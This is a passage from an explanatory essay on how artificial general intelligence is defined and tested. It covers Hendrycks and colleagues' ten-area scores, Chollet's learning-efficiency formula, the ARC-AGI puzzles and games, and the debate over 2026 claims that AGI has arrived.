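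Both models scored zero for storing memories because their developers froze the weights after training. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) compare the result to amnesia, since a model starts each session afresh. Developers can work around this by giving the model long records of earlier work, but Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this becomes impractical when a task builds on weeks of experience.

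In August 2026, the project website where Hendrycks and colleagues publish the scores still listed only these two models. OpenAI and its rivals have released much stronger models since GPT-5, so the 57% score is a poor guide to how close current systems are to general intelligence.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares kinds of AGI definition, credits this definition with fixing its ten areas in advance, so a developer can't pass by choosing only the areas where a system does well. It also points out that covering ten areas is different from coping with unfamiliar conditions, which the definition doesn't require.

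The total can also mislead, because adding the scores lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a system that scores 90% but cannot store any memories, so they recommend reporting the whole profile. If they multiplied the ten scores instead of adding them, GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both get zero.

### One profile, two verdicts

GPT-5 meets one published definition of AGI but not another. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, who declared in 2023 that AGI had arrived, treat generality as the key property. They pointed out that language models could discuss a wide range of topics, carry out many kinds of task, work in several languages, handle more than text, and learn a new task from a few examples. GPT-5 does all of this better than the models they had in mind, so it is an AGI by their standard.

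GPT-5 is not a general intelligence by the standard of Hendrycks and colleagues, because it scores 57 points out of 100. The same scores can also support the opposite verdict. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig ask how many kinds of thing a system can do at all, so GPT-5's 4 points out of 10 for vision count in its favour, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues ask what it has mastered and count the missing 6 against it. In the Levels of AGI, GPT-5 is at least an "Emerging AGI", and whether it is a "Competent" one depends on tasks that Morris and colleagues never specified.

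### Four hard cases

A definition of general intelligence should not exclude people who plainly have it or admit a collection of tools that nobody would call a mind. The table applies four of the standards to three people and one set of programs. It leaves out universal intelligence because that standard has no pass mark.

| | Person who can form no new lasting memories | Paralysed person | Average adult with no profession | Team of narrow programs |
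|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation game | Passes | Passes with a typing aid | Usually passes | Probably fails |
| Most paid work | Fails | Fails if manual work counts | Fails | Could pass |
| Competent AGI | Probably fails | Can pass | Probably fails | Fails if it can't learn |
| 100% on the psychological tests | Fails | Fails on speed | Fails | Could come close |

Someone who loses the ability to form lasting memories at fifty can still talk, reason and use what they have already learned. This person could score at most 90% on the psychological tests and would struggle in most jobs, but it seems wrong to conclude that they no longer have general intelligence. By the same reasoning, frozen weights alone can't disqualify a language model, which also learned a great deal before it stopped learning. A critic can still object that such a model will never master a new job, and that a machine without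 this ability is much less useful than a person. François Chollet, an AI researcher, goes further and defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

Any test that involves physical work puts a paralysed person at a disadvantage, however intelligent they are. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has proposed that an AGI should be able to cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, which a paralysed physicist couldn't do. Hendrycks and colleagues tried to avoid this problem. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), they left out six physical or sensory abilities from a standard list of sixteen. But their speed tests still include reacting quickly and drawing circles with a mouse, so the physicist would lose points for reasons unrelated to thinking. Allowing aids or dropping those tests would fix this.

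A more serious problem is that the average adult would fall short of these definitions, although AGI is supposed to be about as general as that person. No single person outperforms surgeons, translators and engineers at all their jobs, so OpenAI's definition describes something closer to a whole workforce than to one human mind. "Competent AGI" has the same fault to a lesser degree, since an ordinary adult is worse at most skilled tasks than the median person who has the skill. The psychological tests cover calculus and the shape of the sulfur tetrafluoride molecule, and Hendrycks and colleagues accept that a full score implies more mastery than a college degree does.

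Even a standard that seems modest can be hard to meet. Burnell and colleagues describe a system that beats the median person on all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would do so. They are related, so the true share is higher, but most people would still fall below the median on at least one. People can also do poorly in the imitation game, since those who competed with GPT-4.5 convinced the interrogator that they were human only 27% of the time. A machine that fails a strict standard may therefore still be as general as an ordinary person.

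A team of narrow programs exposes the opposite weakness. A thousand programs that each outperformed people at one job could satisfy OpenAI's definition, even if they couldn't learn another. A team could also score many points on the psychological tests, though the programs would have to share information for some tasks, such as following a film, which takes sight, hearing and working memory. Universal intelligence handles this case better, because a fixed team would fail in most of the environments nobody had built a program for.

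Being made of parts is not what disqualifies the team. Burnell and colleagues test a system together with its built-in tools, and note that the human brain also has specialised modules. They admit this is a little like calling a person more intelligent for owning a calculator. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that language models can call on other programs for tasks the models do poorly. If a model can choose and combine such tools for a task that nobody prepared it for, the whole system has a breadth that the separate tools lack.

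The tools have to belong to the system, however. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that another OpenAI model, not GPT-6 Astra, produced the company's proof on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Astra helped to formalise and check it. The proof is evidence of what OpenAI's models can do together, but not of what Astra can do alone.

### The complaint about moving standards

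Many people in AI complain that critics change the standard whenever a machine meets it. Musser describes how the field redrew the boundary between people and machines after programs mastered chess and Go, and again after chatbots arrived. If critics can always change the standard, no machine will ever count as an AGI.

But researchers can reasonably drop a test that turns out not to measure what people thought it did. Chess seemed to need general intelligence until Deep Blue won without it. *Universal Intelligence* makes the same point about tests for randomness. If mathematicians defined a sequence as random whenever it passed a fixed list of tests, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all. Legg and Hutter conclude that researchers should keep the concept fixed and look for better tests.

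By 1964, about sixty years before GPT-4.5 passed the imitation game, philosophers were already arguing that the game relied too much on fallible judges, so they can't have invented the objection to deny GPT-4.5 its success.

The complaint is fairer against critics who never say what would satisfy them. Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage did set a standard, listing ten varied tasks and saying that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. Companies can be just as vague as critics. Heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes new principles in which OpenAI puts less emphasis on AGI than it did in its charter. When the heads of Nvidia and OpenAI suggested in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, neither named a test that it had passed.

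### Is human intelligence general?

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, objects to the word "general". He argues that human intelligence is highly specialised, so calling a human-level machine "general" is misleading.

Vision shows what he means. People recognise a friend's face in a photograph at a glance. If a computer rearranged the pixels by a fixed rule, people would see only noise, though the picture would contain the same information. Legg and Hutter also called the brain "quite specialised", because much of it handles input from the human senses. They wondered whether people would score much higher on their measure than some learning programs.

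LeCun is right that people can't do everything, but most definitions of AGI require only human breadth, which is still remarkable. People learned to do algebra, fly aircraft and write software, although evolution can't have prepared them for any of these. Deep Blue, by contrast, couldn't have adapted even to a change in the rules of chess.

His objection is stronger against the idea that a list of human abilities covers all intelligence. A machine might be very capable in ways that such a list leaves out, and Burnell and colleagues accept that some human abilities may not matter for machines. Goertzel told Musser that the human level is "an arbitrary point". Renaming the goal "human-level AI" would meet LeCun's objection without making the goal easier or harder to reach.

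## Testing the ability to learn something new

Developers who know what a test contains can prepare a system for it, so a high score may reflect their work more than the system's intelligence. François Chollet started from this problem in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that developers can bring a system to almost any level of skill at a known task by building in knowledge of the task or supplying unlimited training data. IBM's engineers, for example, built chess knowledge into Deep Blue. Chollet treats skill as a product of intelligence, which he defines as how efficiently a learner turns existing knowledge and new experience into skills it didn't have before.

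### Chollet's formula

If two people with the same background practise an unfamiliar game for an hour, the one who plays better afterwards has learned more efficiently. Chollet's formula extends this comparison to any learner and any set of tasks. In outline, each task contributes

skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

and the full version, with the notation slightly simplified, is

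I = Avg over T of [ ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD ÷ (P + E) ]

- T is a task, and Avg takes the average over all the tasks in a chosen range.
- θ (theta) is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and ω (omega) is the value placed on solving it.
- C is a course of training that brings the system to that level, and p(C) is the probability of that course. The sum Σ covers only successful courses, so a system that learns the task only some of the time scores lower.
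- GD is generalisation difficulty, meaning how far a solution has to go beyond what worked in training.
- P is the system's prior knowledge of the task, and E is the relevant new information it receives during training.

Chollet measures GD, P and E by the lengths of computer programs. Suppose the shortest program that solves a task is 1,000 bits long. If the system's initial contents supply 200 of those bits, P is 0.2. If training supplies another 300, E is 0.3. GD is 0.6 if the initial contents and the simplest program that fits the training examples still leave 600 bits to write. With θ and ω set to 1, the task contributes 0.6 ÷ (0.2 + 0.3) = 1.2. For a slower learner that needs the same information twice, E is 0.6 and the contribution falls to 0.75. If a system starts with the whole solution, the task contributes 0 because no generalising is needed.

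One of Chollet's examples shows why the simplest rule that fits past cases can fail on new ones. A program learns that the point −0.75 on a line is "false" and the point 0.15 is "true". The simplest rule is that only positive numbers are true, but the next point, −0.1, is also true. A longer program that stored both points and copied the label of the nearer one would have been right.

Like Legg and Hutter's score, the formula depends on shortest programs, which no general method can find. But Chollet rejected their attempt to cover all possible environments. He wanted to compare machines with people on tasks that people can do, because human intelligence is specialised too. For example, people are good at finding a short route through a handful of points on a map, but they do worse than a very simple rule of thumb at finding the longest route.

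*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all people mean by the word. Chollet offered his definition only as a useful guide for research and wrote that others could be equally valid.

### Grid puzzles

Chollet published a test along with the formula, originally named the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus and now called ARC-AGI-1. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the format. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, usually three, and the same unstated rule turns input into output in every pair. The test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new input, with two attempts allowed. The grids are at most 30 by 30. Every task has a different rule, and none requires language or facts about the world. The tasks assume only what children know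 by about the age of four, such as that objects persist, along with small numbers and basic geometry.

According to Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026), typical rules are to complete a pattern, to let objects drop as if under gravity, or to delete everything except the largest shape. In a puzzle with the largest-shape rule, the first input might have a blue shape of six cells on the left and a red shape of two cells on the right, with only the blue one remaining in the output. The rule could be "delete red", "keep the left-hand shape" or "keep the larger shape". In the second pair, a red shape of seven cells on the left remains and a green one of three disappears, so the rule isn't "delete red". In the third pair, the larger shape is on the right and remains, so the rule isn't "keep the left-hand shape" either. The test input has four shapes in new colours, and the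 correct answer keeps only the largest.

Two people who tried the private tasks scored 97% and 98%. In a 2020 contest with 913 teams, the winning program solved about 20% by searching through combinations of operations that its developers had written by hand. Language models that answered without intermediate steps also did badly, and making them larger didn't help much. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, reports that the first systems to do well were models trained to reason step by step, beginning with OpenAI's o1 and o3. Chollet and Mike Knoop founded the organisation to run the benchmarks and yearly competitions.

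ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format, but its rules involve several steps or interact with one another, and people need about five minutes per task instead of 30 seconds. At least two members of the public solved each task. The best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner a year later scored 91.25%. Commercial models have now saturated both benchmarks. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2.

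Some of this improvement probably came from training on ARC material and similar puzzles. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, it presented the grids as plain numbers and mentioned neither ARC nor colours. The model's reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, matching ARC's colour code. Chollet and colleagues concluded that the model had seen a lot of ARC material in training, though they couldn't tell whether Google had intended this or how much it helped. A developer can also have a model invent puzzles of the same type, solve them, check the answers and train on the results, millions of times. Chollet called this "preemptive brute forcing" in remarks to Fast Company, quoted in the forum thread *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions*.

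Researchers at Cognizant showed that a system can score well on ARC-AGI-1 with little general ability. They trained a tiny network only on ARC puzzles, and it solved about 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks after roughly four hours of training and testing on a single chip. It scored only about 17% on ARC-AGI-2.

### A game without instructions

In March 2026 the foundation released ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the puzzles with 135 short games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The game waits for each move, so quick reflexes are no advantage. Players know which controls are available, but nobody tells them what the controls do, what the rules are or how to win. The first level is easy, and later levels combine what players learned in the earlier ones.

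In a game called cd82, one key rotates a container and another dips it in paint or pours the paint out. A pattern appears in the top left corner of the screen. The player has to experiment to find out what each key does and notice that the container's orientation determines where the paint goes. The player then has to guess that the pattern in the corner is the one to copy, and can then plan a sequence of turns and dips. Eight of the 11 people who tried cd82 finished all six levels.

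ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how two leading models of spring 2026 failed at the game. Opus 4.7, from the AI company Anthropic, had identified the rotation by its fourth move and the paint by its sixth, but it never combined the two and scored zero. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 treated the game as a simulation of sand or as Flood-It, a colour-filling game.

Success could mislead a model as well. In another game, ka59, Opus cleared the first level in 37 moves on the false theory that clicking teleported its character. The second level required pushing shapes into matching places, but Opus kept clicking on the targets and got no further.

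### The human study and the scoring

To find out how people learn these games, the foundation tested members of the public in San Francisco. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports 458 participants, while the *ARC-AGI-3* paper reports 486. They each played for 90 minutes, with one attempt at each game, and received about $130 plus $5 for each game they solved. The organisers didn't tell them that the games were a test for AI.

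The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two people, usually out of about ten, solved each one. The foundation revised or dropped games that failed this test. The 100% figure doesn't mean that a typical person solves every game. In the published data for the 25 public games, people completed 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%, and only two of 14 players finished bp35. The private games, which the foundation uses for official scores, are harder.

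The score depends on how many actions a player needs. For each level, the foundation takes the median number of actions among the people who completed it, divides this by the system's number, and squares the result:

level score = (human actions ÷ system's actions)²

A system that needs twice as many actions as the median person gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. A system can earn slightly over 100% on a level, which makes up for a weaker level, but it can't get full marks for a game without finishing it. The foundation first compared systems with the second-best person on each level, but switched to the median because one lucky run could set an unreasonable standard. The switch and a slightly higher cap on level scores together raised results by only about half a point.

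Counting actions penalises blind trial and error. But *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that computation between moves is not counted, so a model can think for any length of time before it acts.

### From under 1% to 100%

When ARC-AGI-3 came out, the best score by a leading model was 0.5%. Within six months, GPT-6 Astra scored close to the maximum. From then on, the foundation reported scores with two harnesses, its own standard one and one that uses the developer's memory features.

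| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Developer's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 70.3% | 100% |

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon also reached 99.1% in November.

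The harnesses differ in what a model can remember. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a problem its engineers found in July. The standard harness threw away the model's private reasoning after each action, though the model could still see its past moves and its brief notes on them. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarise old material instead of losing it, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would have scored 48%.

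Memory made an even larger difference to Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports tests of the model at six settings for how much it reasons before answering. With the standard harness, Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7%. With OpenAI's harness, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting, including the one with no extra reasoning.

The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* treats this gap as a reason to doubt the 99.9%. The objection would be strong if the harness had contained hints about the games. Researchers at Duke University built a harness that did, with hand-made strategies for a few public games. It raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another. OpenAI's harness worked across the private games and only let Astra keep its own thoughts. The people in the study could remember theirs too, so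 the 99.9% is the fairer score to compare with their results.

The standard score is still informative because it measures how well a model chooses what to write down before it forgets everything else. The foundation believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. Neither Astra nor the stronger models of November could do so reliably.

### Fewer moves at a higher price

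In a run with OpenAI's harness, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The median is harder to beat because it excludes everyone who failed the level.

ARC Prize had expected that even when a machine could solve a game, it would need much more exploration than a person, so action efficiency would still separate the two. Instead, leading models tended either to misunderstand a game or to play it about as efficiently as people do. In its notes, Astra recorded objects, coordinates and rules in a compact shorthand of its own and used them to plan several moves ahead, which may explain its efficiency.

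The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. Human testers cost about $13 for each game they attempted, plus any bonus, and most of that paid for their time. ARC Prize estimates that the energy a brain uses on one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity. Astra learned from fewer moves than people did but used far more resources.

### From a high score to general intelligence

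ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. Astra met the efficiency part of this definition on the games, but the games are a small sample of human skills. When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that saturating the benchmark would not prove that AGI had arrived, and it repeated this after Astra's result.

The games also leave out much of what makes ordinary life difficult. They are deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and each has a fixed goal. Someone starting a new job has to deal with unpredictable people and may have to decide what is worth doing. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* raises the related doubt that the whole series might measure a talent for one class of abstract puzzle. The scores give this some support. GPT-5.6 had solved 92.5% of ARC-AGI-2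 but got only 7.8% on the games, and better memory closed only part of the gap. Astra's success at the games may not carry over to the next kind of task either.

Training on similar games is harder to rule out. The foundation deliberately made the private games unlike the public ones, and it requires each game to differ from existing video games and from the rest of the set. It also tries to keep specially prepared systems off the official leaderboard, but it can't inspect how the commercial models it tests were trained. Preparation clearly helps. The system that Tufa Labs entered in the 2026 competition didn't have to be good at anything else, and it won with 72.56% on a separate set of private games, in the same range as the best commercial models with the standard harness.

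Astra's defenders can reasonably reply that it does many other things well. Its records also show it working out rules and correcting plans during play, which it would not need to do if it were simply recalling a stored solution. Several companies reached 97% or more within about two months, which could reflect either a general improvement in models or a rush to train for the same test.

In Chollet's formula, E is the experience a system gains during a game, and P is the relevant knowledge it had at the start. Action counts are a reasonable stand-in for E, but they don't measure P. Irrelevant knowledge, such as the capital of Peru, wouldn't count against Astra, but practice on thousands of similar games would. People bring prior knowledge too, and some testers had presumably played many video games. The results show that Astra learns these games from very few moves, but without an estimate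 of P for both Astra and the testers, they don't show that it is more intelligent than the testers in Chollet's sense.

### Chollet's changing assessment and the next test

The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* reports Chollet's earlier argument that simply making models larger had run its course and that progress would come from systems able to adapt to new problems. In January 2026, he and his colleagues wrote that machines capable of highly efficient adaptation leading to paradigm-shifting innovation were "firmly within the realm of science fiction". A few months later, the *ARC-AGI-3* paper called them "still well outside our reach".

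He told Fast Company that any rapid rise in scores on the new benchmark would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. But he expected developers to prepare for its games as they had for the puzzles, though with more difficulty and at greater expense. After the scores rose, ARC Prize published an analysis that Chollet had reviewed, in which it called Astra a "step-function change" in what leading models can do and accepted that the model had made meaningful progress towards generalisation. The foundation's view of how well machines learn unfamiliar rules has therefore changed a great deal in less than a year, but its doubts about invention remain, since none of the games test that.

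ARC-AGI-4, which the foundation hopes to release in early 2027, will test invention. Faisal reports that its tasks will require people and machines to come up with new ideas, not just apply known ones. Most people rarely invent anything important, so this may be a harder standard than the one Chollet set in December 2024, when he wrote that AGI will have arrived once nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. If ordinary people can do the new tasks and machines can't, the gap he described will remain. But if only exceptional people can do them, a machine could fail ARC-AGI-4 and still be as general as the average person.

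## The claim that general AI has arrived

ARC Prize would not call GPT-6 Astra an AGI, but two leaders of the industry did so within days of its release in September 2026. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, said that he personally thought "we're there", and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived. Neither offered much of an argument, but other people already had. It runs as follows:

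1. Anything that performs competently across a wide range of mental tasks has general intelligence.
2. Current AI systems perform competently across such a range.
3. So current AI systems have general intelligence.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to reject at least one premise. Much of the disagreement is about how strictly to read "competently" and "wide".

### Who makes the claim

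Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, compared the language models of 2023 with ENIAC, a computer from 1945. ENIAC was far slower and less reliable than today's computers, but people recognise it as the first general-purpose electronic computer because its operators could program it for many kinds of calculation. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig expected people to look back on ChatGPT and its rivals as the first general AI, even though they invented court cases and made simple arithmetic mistakes.

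Their most important evidence was that a model can learn a task from a few examples or a description in its prompt. One of their tasks was to find "equiantonyms", a made-up word for opposites with the same number of letters, such as "open" and "shut". A narrow system performs only the tasks its engineers had in mind, but no engineer had to prepare a model for this one. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that language explains the models' breadth. A network has to learn a lot about the world to predict the next word, and users can then ask it about anything they can put into words. The human brain works differently, since some people who lose their language after an injury can still do mathematics and play chess.

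Agüera y Arcas and Norvig limited their claim to information tasks that people can pose and answer in language and that have measurable results. They accepted that manual work remained a major challenge.

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks made a broader case in *Nature* in February 2026. They started from a common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a person can do. Erika Johnson, who described their argument for the University of California, reports that they required breadth across fields such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and strong performance within each. They sorted the evidence into tiers, with ordinary conversation in the lowest, olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problems in several fields in an expert tier, and revolutionary discoveries in a superhuman tier. They judged that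 leading models had reached the expert tier, and they didn't require the superhuman one because so few people reach it.

Chen and his colleagues wanted to demand no more of a machine than of a person. In passages quoted in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, they point out that people judge one another's intelligence from behaviour and conversation, without looking inside anyone's head.

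Brockman and Huang named a particular system but did not define AGI. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) reported Brockman's view on the day of the launch. When Brockman later shared Huang's post, he wrote that the AGI era was beginning "whether you view it as this model, the last one, or the next one", according to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. Testing Astra could not refute this claim, because it also covers the models before and after Astra.

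Huang had already declared AGI achieved in March (Kahn, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*), so Astra can't have been his original reason. His September post also mentioned that OpenAI had trained the model on Nvidia chips (Roytburg, 2026, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*). He therefore had a commercial interest in the claim, though that doesn't make it false. According to Semafor, Mark Gubrud, the physicist who first used the term in 1997, has also said that AGI is here.

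The Next Web (2026) pointed out that OpenAI's official account did not use the term "AGI" when the company launched Astra. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI "a very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026).

### Whether competent behaviour is enough

In a comment on Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin denies that competent behaviour is enough for intelligence. He imagines an enormous look-up table that pairs every possible typed conversation with a sensible reply. A machine that only looked up replies in this table would pass any typed test, but all the intelligence would belong to the people who filled in the table and none to the machine.

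Nobody could build such a table. If each word in a 100-word conversation can be any of 10,000, there are 10⁴⁰⁰ possible conversations, and the visible universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Maudlin replies that the size doesn't matter, because he only wants to show that a system could in principle behave intelligently without being intelligent. He is right about that, but it doesn't settle whether this is true of language models, which are far too small to store all their answers in advance. He adds that an unintelligent system can give good answers without being so large, and cites language models as proof. This assumes that they are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

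His stronger point is that a high exam mark is good evidence of wider competence in a student, but weaker evidence in a system whose developers trained it on thousands of similar questions. Similarly, a shopper can usually recognise real fruit at a glance, but a glance is much less reliable in a shop that also sells good imitations. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig accepted this, writing that the models of 2023 could pass law and medical exams without being fully qualified as lawyers or doctors. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* describes Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to people's unspoken cues. It also warns against the opposite mistake of underestimating a capable test-taker who does badly because the procedure is unfamiliar.

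Behaviour is the best evidence when a task is new and nobody could have supplied the answer. Critics can still look for failures in unfamiliar cases, or for an explanation of a model's success that doesn't involve thinking. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) concludes that both strategies seriously challenge the attribution of minds to language models, but that neither is decisive.

Some critics use "intelligence" to mean more than competence. In *The Illusion of AGI or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, published by Tech Policy Press, Salvaggio describes it as an inner state that lets someone raise and resolve doubts. By that definition, no test score could establish AGI. But if AGI means a machine with about as broad a range of abilities as a person, someone can deny that the machine has an inner life and still agree that it can do what people do.

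Daniel Story, another commenter at Daily Nous, sees an inconsistency in the *Nature* argument. Chen and his colleagues define general intelligence by what people can do, but when critics object that some of those tasks need a body, Chen's group replies that this demand is biased towards humans. They could restrict the definition to tasks that need no body, but then their conclusion would cover less than it seems to. *Turing cycles* (2026) makes a related complaint, that Chen and his colleagues switch from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as if the two terms meant the same thing.

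### Mathematics, software and forecasting

The evidence that AI systems are competent has become much stronger since the *Nature* article, especially in mathematics. Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger, but mathematicians have proved that pairs of primes within a certain distance of each other never stop appearing. For more than a decade, the smallest distance for which anyone could prove this was 246. Julia Stadlmann recently reduced it to 240, and then Astra helped lower it to 186, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

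In November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which Gil Kalai discusses in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False* (2026). The conjecture concerns polyhedra, which are flat-faced shapes, such as cubes, that can have any number of dimensions. In some planning problems, each corner of a polyhedron represents a possible plan, and a program looks for the best one by moving along the edges. The conjecture held that a fairly short path along the edges connects any two corners, even when the polyhedron has many faces and dimensions. The AI proved that some polyhedra have corners with no such path between them, and the proof-checking program Lean verified the proof.

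GeekRadar reports in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) that an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture in December by constructing "exotic" spheres. These can be matched to the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly.

In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, more than were resolved between 1992 and 2025. Counterexamples made up a smaller share of the AI results than of recent human ones, although some people had thought counterexamples were AI's main strength.

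Nobody could have copied these proofs from the training data, so they are strong evidence against the view that models can only repeat what people have written, but weaker evidence of breadth. Marcus, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro argue in *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence* that success at particular tasks, even solving open problems, is not sufficient evidence of general intelligence. They are right, since a machine could be brilliant at mathematics and useless elsewhere, as Deep Blue was outside chess. But the systems that do mathematics now also do many other things. It also matters which system produced each result, because Astra helped with the result on primes, but OpenAI used a different model for the exotic spheres.

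Models now do substantial work in software too. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner describes how Anthropic's Claude translated Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, into Rust, another programming language. The original had about 535,000 lines, and the work took 11 days with one engineer supervising. Translation is easier to check than new work, because engineers can compare the translated program's behaviour with the original's.

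Forecasting covers a wider range of subjects, and the answers don't exist until after the forecasts. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). Ben Wilson compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI systems in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026). The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. They had led by 20 points in spring 2025.

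### Paid work, easy questions and housework

Records and prizes show what a system can do at its best. Mazeika and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025 to measure whether AI can do the work people need from day to day. They gave AI agents real projects that freelancers had done for pay, and counted how often the result was at least as good as the professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. GPT-6 Astra, the model that Huang had called AGI, reached about 21%.

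This comparison is demanding because each project measures the agent against someone who does that kind of work for a living. Few freelancers could match the others in every trade. Even a second professional in the same trade wouldn't always equal the first, so an agent could be as good as the professionals and still score below 100%. The result shows that agents can't yet replace the whole group of freelancers, but not that agents have a narrower range of skills than an individual freelancer.

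In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard the group expects of its employees on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% against that standard, and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people. Epoch AI's staff are specialists, so an ordinary adult would presumably fail to meet the standard too. But settling for a first attempt is a fault of judgement that more specialist knowledge would not necessarily fix.

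*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, 2026) has the opposite design. Its 544 questions are easy for people and are based on questions that at least one model had got wrong. The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to answer correctly on repeated tries and on close variants of each question. Visual perception caused 73% of the errors, and more time to reason helped models much less with pictures than with text.

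Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was sure that an eight-year-old can do some trivial things that Astra can't. The exam results somewhat support him, although the high scores on a single try suggest that such questions are getting harder to find. People make careless mistakes too, so the fairest comparison would require the same consistency from them.

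AI is much further from human level at housework. In *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, Laurente-Ticong describes a test that the firm Artificial Analysis published in November 2026. Nine language models controlled a simulated humanoid robot by writing code, while separate software kept it balanced. The models practised each of ten household and industrial tasks five times, then attempted it in a room with a different layout and lighting. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 71 points out of 100, including partial credit, and completed 61 of its 100 trials. The older GPT-6 Astra scored 46.1.

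All nine models steered the robot through a warehouse perfectly, and GPT-6.2 Astra played a toy piano. But no model got a single piece of laundry into the washing machine, and the models put away five dishes in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher. The main problem was grasping. Whenever a model put a box on a shelf, it did so by squeezing the box between the robot's palms.

Some of this weakness may lie in the control software. In a separate experiment with real robotic arms, a firm called Robocurve kept the same model, Astra, but let it adjust the speed of movement and send several commands at once. Astra then stood three bottles upright in all ten attempts, up from five, and the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to four. But a person can pick up an unfamiliar cup without such help from an engineer, so the results still count against any claim that these systems can do almost everything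 people can.

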